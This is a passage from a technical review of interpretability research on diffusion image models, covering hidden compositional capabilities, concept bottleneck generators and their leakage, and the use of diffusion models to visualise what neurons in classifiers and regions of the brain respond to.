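If a model has a 50% chance of having each of three independent abilities, it has all three only 12.5% of the time, rising to 73% when each chance is 90%. An average of the three scores rises more smoothly, but a small red triangle still earns partial credit when the prompt asks for a small blue one. In this experiment, colour was the limiting ability.

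Rarity also matters, but more for some concepts than others. The model quickly learned to change colour once the training set contained about ten large blue circles, but learning to change shape required more large red triangles. In a test on celebrity photographs, the model again tended to learn nearer combinations before more distant ones. It learned one unseen combination before the training classes, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to gender imbalance in the data.

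### Abilities that prompts do not reveal

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked how a diffusion model learns concepts in what they call concept space, where each axis represents one concept. Plotting how accurately the model draws each concept during training gives a path through this space. They made 2,048 images per class at 32×32 pixels, trained the model on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested it on small blue ones.

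The speed of learning depended on the concept signal, which is how much the image changes when the concept does:

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

Increasing the contrast between red and blue in the training images made the model learn colour sooner, and increasing the difference in size did the same for size. A request for a small blue circle at first produced small red circles when the size difference was the stronger signal, and large blue ones when the colour contrast was stronger.

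In some of five training runs, the model could draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts after about 8,000 training steps, but in the others it never could. Park, Okawa and colleagues then intervened on earlier versions of the same models, either by adding and subtracting concept directions in the activations or by exaggerating the colour values in the prompt, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Either intervention produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000.

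Neither intervention worked much before step 6,000, and both started to work at about the same time. This suggests that something in the model had changed, and that the interventions were not simply forcing an image it had no real ability to produce. The researchers also put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions, which then drew small blue circles from ordinary prompts, again starting at about the same point in training. In the later steps, the model seems mainly to learn how to connect the prompt to an ability it already has.

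In a more realistic example using celebrity photographs, the model never learned to generate women with hats from ordinary prompts in 2 million training steps, but changing its activations produced them.

Captions can also keep an ability hidden. Captions for photographs of strawberries rarely include the word "red", so a model may treat redness as part of being a strawberry. To imitate this, the researchers removed the word "red" from a growing share of the labels for red triangles. As that share grew, the triangles the model drew when asked for a blue one shifted from blue through purple to red. The same mechanism might explain why FLUX.1-schnell draws red stop signs when the prompt asks for white ones, but nobody has traced that error to captions.

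Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, offer a mathematical explanation for the order. In a one-layer linear model, the learned share of concept k at time t is about

1 − exp(−a_k · t), with a_k = s_k² + μ_k²/n

where μ_k is the strength of the concept, s_k is the spread of the data along its axis, and n is the number of concepts. For two concepts with strengths 1 and 2 and very little spread, the rates are about 0.5 and 2. At t = 1, the model has learned 39% of the weaker concept and 86% of the stronger one. Deeper models can take a detour, in which they improve on an unseen combination, get worse, and then improve again. Yang and colleagues saw this in a small diffusion model as well, so a test at a single point in training can be misleading.

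These experiments have one object per image, few concepts and almost perfect labels. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions directly to large models, whose concepts depend on one another in ways that size and colour don't. The step counts in particular apply only to these setups.

### Concepts that a model neglects or overuses

A model can have seen plenty of examples of a concept and still rarely produce it. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, look for such concepts without a list prepared in advance:

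1. Take 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and generate a new image from each caption.
2. Convert the real and generated images to activations of DINOv2, a newer version of DINO.
3. Run both sets through the same sparse autoencoder, which has 32,000 features, each treated as a concept.
4. Compare each concept's average activation in the two sets.

The comparison for concept k is

δ(k) = σ(m_gen − m_real) = e^(m_gen) / (e^(m_gen) + e^(m_real))

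where m_gen and m_real are the average activations and σ is the same function as in a linear probe. A value of 0.5 means equal averages. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. Suppose a feature for bird feeders averages 3.0 on the real images and 0.5 on the generated ones. Then

δ = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^3) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 20.09) = 0.076

and the concept counts as suppressed.

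δ depends only on the difference between the averages, not on the ratio of how often the concept occurs in each set, despite its form. The averages must differ by more than ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for δ to cross either threshold. A concept that averages 0.4 on real images and is absent from the generated ones gets a δ of 0.40, which looks almost normal. Comparing how often a feature is active in each set would catch such cases.

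Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. In all four, δ values were more extreme for suppressed concepts than for exaggerated ones. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the plain white areas of documents, which all four models failed to reproduce. Pans were missing only from Kandinsky's images. Exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wood-textured backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. The δ values of the two Stable Diffusion models had a correlation of 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Part of the pattern therefore seems specific to each family of models.

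Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger discrepancies, which suggests that the training data is one cause. But a low δ could also have other causes. Web captions often leave out much of what a photograph shows, and a model can't be expected to add a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention. Strong guidance reduces variety, so it may suppress unusual concepts that the model could otherwise draw. DINOv2 may respond differently to a real bird feeder and a generated one, or have no feature for a concept.

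Several checks can separate these explanations. Prompting for the concept by name tests whether the caption caused the problem, and repeating the comparison at several guidance strengths tests whether the sampler did. People or a separate detector can check the generated images for the concept. Splitting the real images into two random halves and computing δ between them shows how large a difference arises by chance.

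## Building named concepts into the generator

The methods described so far examine models that learned only to remove noise, so a concept the researcher cares about may not have a usable counterpart in the model. Ante-hoc methods choose the concepts first and train the generator to use them. The usual design is a concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2020. A bird classifier with a bottleneck, for example, first predicts named properties such as bill colour, then predicts the species from those properties. Bottlenecks are harder to use in a generator, because properties that are enough to identify a species still leave out most of what a picture of the bird has to contain.

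### A bottleneck in the middle of the U-Net

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, therefore gave the bottleneck an extra channel for everything that isn't on the list. They tried the design on diffusion models and on two older kinds of image generator, variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a diffusion model, the bottleneck comes right after the middle block of the U-Net. At each denoising step it works as follows:

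1. A small network reads the middle block's output h and computes two vectors for each concept i, w_i⁺ for when the concept is present and w_i⁻ for when it is absent.
2. Another network reads both vectors and predicts the probability ĉ_i that the concept is present.
3. The bottleneck mixes the vectors according to that probability: w_i = ĉ_i · w_i⁺ + (1 − ĉ_i) · w_i⁻.
4. A further network computes the extra channel, w_{k+1}, where k is the number of named concepts.
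5. The second half of the U-Net receives all k + 1 vectors.

To change a concept, the user replaces its predicted probability ĉ_i with another value. Suppose the two vectors for "smiling" are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the model predicts a probability of 0.1. The mixed vector is (0.2, 0.9). Setting the probability to 1 changes it to (2, 0), while the vectors for the other concepts and the extra channel stay the same. If training has worked, the later layers then remove noise in a way that suits a smiling face. The altered image enters the next step, where the bottleneck recomputes all its values.

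Training minimises

L = L_task + α · L_con + β · L_orth

L_task is the generator's ordinary loss. L_con is the cross-entropy of the concept predictions, so if a face is smiling, predicting 0.1 for "smiling" gives a loss of 2.3 and predicting 0.9 gives 0.11. L_orth is the average absolute cosine similarity between the extra channel and each concept's vector, and is meant to stop the extra channel from duplicating the named concepts. The weights α and β set the balance between the three losses.

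Ismail and colleagues tested the importance of each part only on a GAN. Their steering score, explained below, was 25.6% for the full design, 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, 16.5% without the extra channel and 11.0% without the concept loss. Removing the extra channel also raised FID to 44.1, so the named concepts alone were far from enough to produce good images.

The U-Net's skip connections bypass the bottleneck, so a concept that reaches the output through them may be hard to control from there. The backgrounds in Haas and colleagues' face swaps apparently reached the output through these connections.

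### Steering, accuracy and image quality

To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept on real images. Each classifier was at least 98% accurate. They generated images until they had 1,000 in which the classifier didn't find the concept, then switched the concept on and generated again. The score is the percentage of new images in which the classifier found the concept. They compared the bottleneck with classifier-free guidance and with classifier guidance, which steers generation using the gradients of a separate classifier. Celeb-A is a collection of celebrity faces, and CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

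| Diffusion model | CUB, 10 concepts (%) | Celeb-A, 8 concepts (%) | Celeb-A, 40 concepts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Classifier guidance | 2.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |

The bottleneck did roughly two to seven times as well as the alternatives, but it still failed to switch a concept on about six times out of seven. The alternatives also look surprisingly weak. Classifier-free guidance makes prompts effective in Stable Diffusion, but here it added the requested attribute to at most 7% of images, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed much of the gap.

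Image quality hardly suffered. On Celeb-A at 64×64 pixels, FID was 9.3 with the bottleneck and 9.1 without it.

Ismail and colleagues give less evidence about concept accuracy, with no table of how often the diffusion model's ĉ_i is correct. The nearest figure comes from coloured handwritten digits. They set one colour and one digit in 50 samples, checked the images by eye, and found that 96% matched the settings. A similar check on faces, for "male" and "smiling", gave 87%, but with a VAE whose steering scores for those concepts were only 14.3% and 19.4%. The steering test is harder because it uses only images that lack the concept, whereas a random face may already match the new setting. Even so, the gap is large enough that the 96% shouldn't be taken as a steering rate.

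The concept loss helps show whether a model has learned a concept. When the researchers randomised the concept labels, accuracy on validation images never rose above chance. They also trained a diffusion model with the labels for Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade swapped. Switching on "Thomas Kinkade" produced a picture in Van Gogh's style, which pointed to the faulty labels. Presumably, anyone could spot the same mistake just as easily in a text-to-image model trained on swapped captions by typing in the painter's name.

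The largest image experiment used part of LAION at 256×256 pixels, with 155 artistic styles, celebrities and fictional characters as concepts. It took 240 hours of computing on V100 graphics cards. The only evidence that steering works at this scale is a set of example images.

### Concepts as inputs or latent channels

A simpler way to build concepts into the generator is to condition it on them. *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks* (2024) extends classifier-free guidance from one class label to a list of yes-or-no concepts, each with its own learned embedding. A mask lets the user specify only some of them. This lets the user control the image but doesn't explain it, because the model doesn't output which of the unspecified concepts it used.

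*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a bottleneck inside the network suits a GAN, which makes an image in one pass, better than a diffusion model, which passes through the bottleneck many times. Its method, CBDiffuse, instead gives concepts their own channels in the latent, so that denoising takes place along those channels. This should also reduce the problem with skip connections, because only the latent passes from one step to the next. CBDiffuse steered generation better than earlier methods on CUB and CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of celebrity faces.

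### Probabilities from energies

A bottleneck predicts each concept separately, but concepts depend on one another and on what the user asked for. *Energy-Based Conceptual Diffusion Model* combines the instruction y, the concepts c and the image x in a single energy E(x, c, y), which is low when the three fit together. In an energy-based model, energies turn into probabilities by the rule

p(c | x, y) = exp(−E(x, c, y)) / Σ_c′ exp(−E(x, c′, y))

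where the sum runs over all the possible concept settings. Suppose the instruction is "Nighthawk" and only the colour of the bird's crown is in doubt. If the energy is 1 for a brown crown and 3 for a black one, the probability of brown is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88. The same energy can answer other questions, depending on which of the three one holds fixed. With the image left open and the crown set to brown, for example, low-energy images are corrected versions of a nighthawk that the model had drawn with a black crown. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, had used the same idea in classifiers to capture interactions between concepts.

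Diffusion models fit into this framework because their noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of an energy, the negative log-probability of the noisy image. However, the method adds energy networks for the concepts to a pretrained diffusion model. These networks estimate how well a concept fits an image, but their estimates may not reflect what the denoising network used to draw it. The probabilities also need checking. For example, about 88% of the images given a 0.88 probability of a brown crown should have one.

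### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni et al., 2025) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and trains a small concept-bottleneck autoencoder on its activations. The method is post-hoc, although it borrows the bottleneck from ante-hoc methods. The generator learned its concepts without reference to the list of named concepts, and the autoencoder learns to map between the two.

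1. Generate images from random noise and record the activations at one layer. This takes no real photographs.
2. Label the images with an existing classifier, or with CLIP, which needs only the names of the concepts.
3. Train an encoder to predict these labels from the activations, with an extra channel for everything else, and a decoder to turn the encoder's output back into the activations.
4. Change a concept in the encoder's output, decode it and finish the image. Train the autoencoder so that the new image shows the changed concept.

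Their other method, the concept controller, trains only the concept predictor and has no decoder. To change a concept, it adjusts the activations by gradient steps until the predictor produces the desired output. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used a probe in much the same way to move objects in Stable Diffusion.

Kulkarni and colleagues report an average improvement of about 25% over earlier work and training that is 4 to 15 times faster. The 25% figure combines results from GANs and diffusion models, and the training times exclude the time needed to train the generator they started from. Their user study checked both the concept predictions and the edits, but only for two concepts on StyleGAN2, a GAN, so it doesn't show how people would judge the diffusion version.

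In diffusion models, the bottleneck operates only at t < 400. At t = 400 on Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image's weight in the mixture of image and noise is 0.44, and the layout has usually settled long before. The limit may exist because a classifier can't label a picture that is still mostly noise. The bottleneck therefore doesn't explain the earlier steps, when the layout forms.

Labels from other networks are easy to obtain but can be wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that learned their concepts from vision-language models. On some tasks these models' labels differed considerably from experts' labels, and classifiers with high concept accuracy didn't reliably do well on other measures of concept quality. If CLIP labels most women in make-up as smiling, a "smiling" unit trained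 on its labels will add make-up, and a test that also uses CLIP won't detect the error.

*EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a finished generator but removes the extra channel, so all information has to pass through the named concepts. Its first version, *CoCo-Bot* (2025), used latent vectors from StyleGAN2, so it too doesn't establish whether the approach works for diffusion models. A short list of attributes can't specify a whole face, so the remaining details presumably come from the random starting point.

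### Factors without names

Some designs build structure into the generator without naming any concepts. A diffusion autoencoder trains an encoder together with the denoising network. The encoder compresses each image into one vector that holds most of the image's content, and the starting noise supplies the remaining detail. Users can look for concept directions in the space of these vectors, much as Kwon and colleagues did in h-space. DisDiff splits a pretrained model's noise prediction into several parts, each meant to control one factor of variation, such as colour or shape. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery with Dirichlet Concept Diffusion Models* also learns components without labels, then checks whether they support interventions.

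As with principal components, these methods need no annotations, but people may not recognise the factors they find. Ismail and colleagues give this as a reason for supervising the concepts.

### Leakage

A unit that predicts "smiling" correctly may also carry other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept, but nothing penalises it for containing more, so in the extreme case every unit could encode the entire image.

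Suppose a unit outputs 2 for smiling faces with glasses and 4 for smiling faces without them. A sigmoid turns these values into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, so the model correctly predicts a smile in both cases. But the difference between the values also encodes whether the face has glasses, and later layers can use that information. Changing the unit to remove the smile may then change the glasses too.

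Ismail and colleagues' layer has even more room for leakage. It computes w_i⁺ and w_i⁻ from h, so even when the probability is exactly 1, the vector w_i⁺ can contain anything about the image. They concede that leakage is a limitation.

Almudévar and colleagues measure leakage by choosing a property N that isn't among the named concepts. They train one small network to predict N from the true concept labels C, and another to predict it from those labels plus the units Z. The score is the share of the uncertainty about N that the units remove:

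leakage = [H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

H(N) is the entropy of the property, and the other two terms are the networks' average prediction losses. The table gives the results, in per cent, for properties that help with the classifier's task. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects with known properties, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. Ismail and colleagues adapted their layer from concept embedding models, which are classifiers.

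| Classifier | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No concept training | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 |
| Minimal bottleneck, strongest penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 |

On two of the three datasets, concept embeddings leaked more than a network that had never been trained on concepts.

Almudévar and colleagues' remedy is the minimal bottleneck in the last row. It adds an information bottleneck, which penalises any information a unit carries about the image beyond its own concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to adding noise to the unit and penalising its squared distance from a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. In the example with glasses, the penalty pulls both 2 and 4 towards 3, and the difference disappears. Concept accuracy stayed about the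 same, but accuracy on the main task in MPI3D, recognising an object's shape, fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The named concepts didn't determine the shape, so the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy had depended on leaked information. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little of the leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two simpler remedies: passing on only a 0 or 1 for each concept, and training the two halves of the model separately. In the diffusion version, rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 wouldn't be enough, because the information is in the vectors. The vectors would also have to be constant instead of depending on h.

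All of these tests used classifiers. A generator needs the information that a strict bottleneck removes, so it would have to keep the extra channel. That channel can leak in the other direction by carrying the named concepts, and the orthogonality loss doesn't prevent this. Suppose the vector for "smiling" is (1, 0) on smiling faces and (−1, 0) on others, while the extra channel is (0, 1) on smiling faces and (0, −1) on others. The cosine similarity is zero in every image, so the loss is at its minimum, yet the extra channel still encodes whether the face is smiling. If the later layers read the smile from the extra channel, changing the "smiling" unit does nothing. Such leakage may be one reason for the low steering scores.

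Anyone with a trained model and some labelled faces can check for both kinds of leakage:

1. Take new labelled photographs, add several amounts of noise, run them through the model, and record the concept vectors and the extra channel.
2. Train one small network to predict glasses from the "smiling" label, and another to predict them from that label plus the vector for "smiling". If the vector improves predictions on held-out photographs, the unit leaks.
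3. Train one network to predict smiling from the labels of all the other concepts, and another from those labels plus the extra channel. If the channel improves predictions, it carries the concept, or something closely tied to it.
4. Generate a smiling face and an unsmiling one. Generate each again from the same noise with its own concept vectors but the other's extra channel. If the expressions change, the later layers use the leaked information. Do the same with the skip connections.

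If half of the faces wear glasses, H(N) is 1 bit. If the network's loss then falls from 0.95 to 0.60 bits when it also receives the "smiling" vector, the leakage is 35%. Leakage should be close to zero when the vectors come from the wrong images. As with any probe, a low score on the real vectors is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Built-in and added bottlenecks compared

The main difficulty with building concepts in is the need for labeled images. For the LAION experiment, Ismail and colleagues used only concepts with at least 2,500 images each. Fewer labels may be enough, as their GAN could be steered just as well when only about 20% of its training images had them. Adding a new concept also requires retraining the generator, whereas a bottleneck added to a frozen generator needs only a new autoencoder. But the autoencoder can't supply a concept that the frozen generator can't produce.

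Both kinds of bottleneck cover only the concepts that someone has listed. Sparse autoencoders can find others, but they may miss the ones a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined 65,536 features of CLIP's image network and found no feature for 27–45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet, the dataset they had trained on. Only 19% of the features scored above average both for matching a concept and for steering towards it, close to the 17% expected if the two properties were unrelated. How well a feature matched a concept therefore hardly indicated how useful it was for steering. Their method, another post-hoc hybrid, deletes the worst features and adds a bottleneck for the missing concepts. It improved interpretability by 32.1% and steering by 14.5%, averaged over two vision-language models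 and an image generator.

The main image-quality result for the built-in approach is the FID of 9.3 on small faces. An added bottleneck can't harm ordinary generation, because users can leave it out. When they use it, the autoencoder's reconstruction errors can affect the image.

Researchers have demonstrated diffusion models with built-in named concepts on Celeb-A, CelebA-HQ, CUB, coloured digits and the LAION subset. The 1024×1024 faces in Ismail and colleagues' paper come from a GAN. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a bottleneck U-Net to explain classifiers. No one seems to have trained a text-to-image model as large as SDXL or FLUX.1 with built-in named concepts.

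The best evidence that this could work at scale comes from a text model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters. It reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow as training compute increased a thousandfold. Larger models also separated the named concepts from the extra channel more cleanly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

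This was easier for text than it would be for images, for two reasons. An automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens, and the concept module sits directly before the final linear layer, so each concept's contribution to the next word can be calculated exactly. In the U-Net, half the network comes after the bottleneck, so a concept's contribution to the image can't be calculated this way.

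## Showing what units in another network respond to

A diffusion model can also help explain other networks. A neuron in an image classifier outputs one number for each image, and researchers want to know which concept makes that number large. As with sparse features, looking at the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly may not reveal the concept. A diffusion model can generate new images that activate the neuron strongly, or images that test a proposed concept. The same methods work for a classifier's outputs and for models that predict how a region of the brain responds to a picture.

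### Why optimising pixels gives unnatural images

The older approach starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels x in the direction that increases the neuron's activation a:

x ← x + s · ∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) is the gradient of the activation and s is the step size. An image that strongly activates a neuron needn't contain anything recognisable, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, can raise the activation by about 15, yet nobody would notice the change. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that even newer versions of this approach produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant details, especially on large modern networks.

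In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier processes such images the same way as photographs. They optimised an image for each output class of Inception-V1, an older image classifier, and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, an image optimised for "cat" caused activations about as different from those for cat photographs as photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

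### Guiding the denoising steps

A diffusion model keeps the search closer to natural images. At each denoising step, the sampler moves the running estimate of the clean image slightly in the direction that excites the neuron:

x̂_0 ← x̂_0 + s · ∇a(x̂_0)

The next step starts from the altered image, and the denoising network tends to remove patterns that don't look like its training images. The gradient comes from the clean estimate because the classifier has not learned to handle heavy noise. The neuron has little influence on the image if s is too small, and the unnatural patterns can return if s is too large.

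Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, used guidance of this kind to study the human visual cortex. Their method, BrainDiVE, needs a model that predicts brain activity from an image. They built a separate model for each person using the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Each of the four people in the main analysis saw 10,000 photographs three times. The model converts a photograph to a CLIP vector scaled to length 1, and a linear layer predicts the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, from that vector.

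To generate an image for a brain region, Luo and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an empty prompt and changed its noise prediction at every step:

ε′ = ε − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · g

The vector g is the gradient of the region's average predicted response, multiplied by a fixed strength. Using ε′ in the formula for the clean estimate moves the estimate by g · (1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, this factor is about 3.3 at t = 500 and 0.11 at t = 100, so a gradient of the same size moves the estimate about 30 times as far in the middle of generation as near the end.

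As a test, they targeted regions known to respond most strongly to faces, places, bodies, words or food. They generated 1,000 images for each region, kept the 100 with the highest predicted response, and used a CLIP-type network to sort those into the five categories. The table gives the percentage of images that matched the region's known category, averaged over the five kinds of region.

| Images | Person 1 | Person 2 |
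| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 photographs | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 100 photographs with the highest measured response | 53.0 | 63.6 |
| 100 generated images with the highest predicted response | 77.0 | 78.8 |

The generated images show the preferred category more clearly, but the comparison favours them. Noise in the measured responses can put the wrong photographs into the top 100, whereas predicted responses don't contain this noise. CLIP-type networks were also used both to guide the image generation and to evaluate the results, so the two steps may share errors.

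BrainDiVE also revealed differences between two regions that both prefer faces, the fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA). Human raters, rather than CLIP, compared groups of images for the two regions. They judged the generated FFA images to have more realistic faces in 52–89% of comparisons, depending on whose brain model had guided the images, and the OFA images in 4–22%. For the photographs that activated each region most, the figures were 34–45% and 18–25%. The difference also exists in real photographs, but the generated images exaggerate it. For abstract shapes, the exaggeration was extreme in one person. Raters chose the OFA images in 80% of comparisons and the FFA images in 6%, compared with 24% and 21% for photographs. Guidance may have isolated a real preference that is hard to see in ordinary photographs, or it may have turned a small error in the brain model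 into a large visual difference.

Showing the generated images to people in a scanner would decide the question, but Luo and colleagues did not do this. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports such an experiment with its own synthesised images. The images strongly activated the targeted regions, and those optimised for the average of four people's predicted responses worked across people. This supports the general approach, although it doesn't test BrainDiVE's images. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) uses a different brain model in BrainDiVE and again produces images that fit the regions' known preferences.

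### Optimising the prompt and the starting noise

Instead of adjusting each step, a researcher can optimise what goes into the diffusion model. Because DDIM without fresh noise is deterministic, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, could compute how a neuron's activation depends on the starting noise, the prompt vectors and the vectors of the empty prompt, with separate prompt vectors for every denoising step. One update works as follows:

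1. Generate an image and run the classifier on it.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step.
3. Change the starting noise and prompt vectors in the direction that increases the activation.

Storing the whole calculation would take too much memory, so the method recomputes parts of it during the backward pass. A diffusion model makes tiny, meaningless changes less likely but doesn't rule them out, so Augustin and colleagues also averaged the gradient over randomly cropped, slightly noisy copies of the image. In their example, the gradient had been scattered across a photograph of a bird, and averaging concentrated it on the bird.

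DiG-IN examines neurons in the last layer before the output of an ImageNet classifier. To find a good starting prompt for each neuron, it uses a vision-language model to list the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then draws each object, and the object whose images activate the neuron most on average becomes the starting prompt.

For several neurons, the best word was "water". Images generated from that word alone activated them only weakly, but the optimised images activated them more strongly than any training photograph. Four of these neurons responded most to different kinds of water, and images optimised for one did not strongly activate the others. This is good evidence that the images reflect what each neuron responds to, because a general tendency of Stable Diffusion to draw attractive water would have affected all four. However,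 the method shows only one concept for each neuron, and a neuron may respond strongly to several.

Augustin and colleagues also started from real photographs and raised or lowered one neuron's activation while keeping the main object the same. They chose neurons that earlier work had labelled spurious, meaning they respond to something that tends to accompany the class. Raising the activation of a neuron linked to fiddler crabs added sand, and lowering it removed sand. They then used a heat map to measure how much of the activation came from outside the object. The share was 0.77–0.86 for four spurious neurons and 0.31–0.50 for four neurons labelled as responding to the object. Keeping the object fixed pushes changes into the background, which raises the share for both kinds of neuron, so the gap between them is more informative than either share alone.

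### From optimised words to a written report

An optimised prompt vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so people still have to interpret the picture. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. It places a few trainable vectors before a fixed phrase with blanks, and BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes the phrase. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed phrase. The classifier's response to that image provides the gradient for updating the vectors, while all the networks stay unchanged.

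The gradient passes through so many networks that it becomes too weak to train the vectors well. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore record which word has worked best on average in each blank, and add a loss that makes BERT more likely to choose it. They tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, half with mostly spurious features and half with features of the object itself. The table gives the percentage of images, out of 100 generated per class, that the classifier assigned to the target class.

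| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with object features | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| DiffExplainer, which optimises vectors | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER without the extra loss | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Nearly all of DEXTER's gain over the class name comes from classes with spurious features. This makes sense if the words it finds describe the surroundings that the classifier relies on.

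A vision-language model writes each report by captioning 50 of the images and then, in a second run, looking for patterns in the captions. Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In one training set, men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older one, while another set was balanced. A hundred people rated how well the reports identified whether a classifier had a gender bias, and the average rating was 4.0 out of 5. The raters already knew which classifiers were biased, so this is weaker evidence than if they had worked it out from the reports.

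The words were also useful on real photographs. The researchers used DEXTER's words and CLIP to find groups of photographs on which a blond-hair classifier might fail, then retrained the classifier to do well on all the groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% when the retraining used the true group labels. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class and requires no photographs, though the retraining does.

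### Testing a proposed concept

All these methods search for an image that excites the unit. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, instead propose a concept and use generated images to test it:

1. Collect the photographs that activate the neuron most, and keep a subset that CLIP considers similar to one another.
2. Arrange them in a grid and ask GPT-4V, a vision-language model, what they have in common.
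3. Ask a language model for five sibling concepts, which belong to the same broader category. For "golden retriever", these could be other breeds of dog.
4. Have the language model write pairs of captions, one with the proposed concept and one with a sibling.
5. Generate 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, using SDXL Turbo.
6. Compare the neuron's activation on every possible pair of images, one from each set.

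The score is the share of the 2,500 pairs in which the image with the concept activates the neuron more than the other image does. A score of 0.5 is therefore chance level, as with AUC.

The choice of siblings matters a lot. In an invented example, the proposed concept is "golden retriever", and four golden retriever images have activations of 9, 8, 7 and 4.

| Images without the concept | Activations | Pairs won by golden retrievers | Score |
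| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other breeds of dog | 8.5, 6, 5, 3 | 11 of 16 | 0.69 |
| Bicycles | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |

The images of other breeds show that the neuron responds to dogs in general, with at most a mild preference for golden retrievers. With only four images of each kind, even that preference could be due to chance. Comparing golden retrievers only with bicycles would have made "golden retriever" seem a perfect name for the neuron.

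For one neuron in a CLIP network, the name "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984 against sibling concepts such as tennis merchandise. Hoang and colleagues also applied the naming method to the first 100 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, for which the correct answers are known. They counted 99 as interpretable, compared with 11 for an earlier method called FALCON, but accepted broader or related concepts as well as exact ones. The neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads were all named "sharks". Comparison with sibling concepts works well for detecting names that are too narrow, but detecting one that is too broad, such as "sharks", requires the images with the concept to include several kinds of shark.

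The language model can also choose a bad sibling, such as "rectangles" for "lines", which is a poor choice because rectangles contain lines. Even if a neuron's score is perfect, it may also respond to something unrelated that nobody proposed.

### Details that come from the diffusion model

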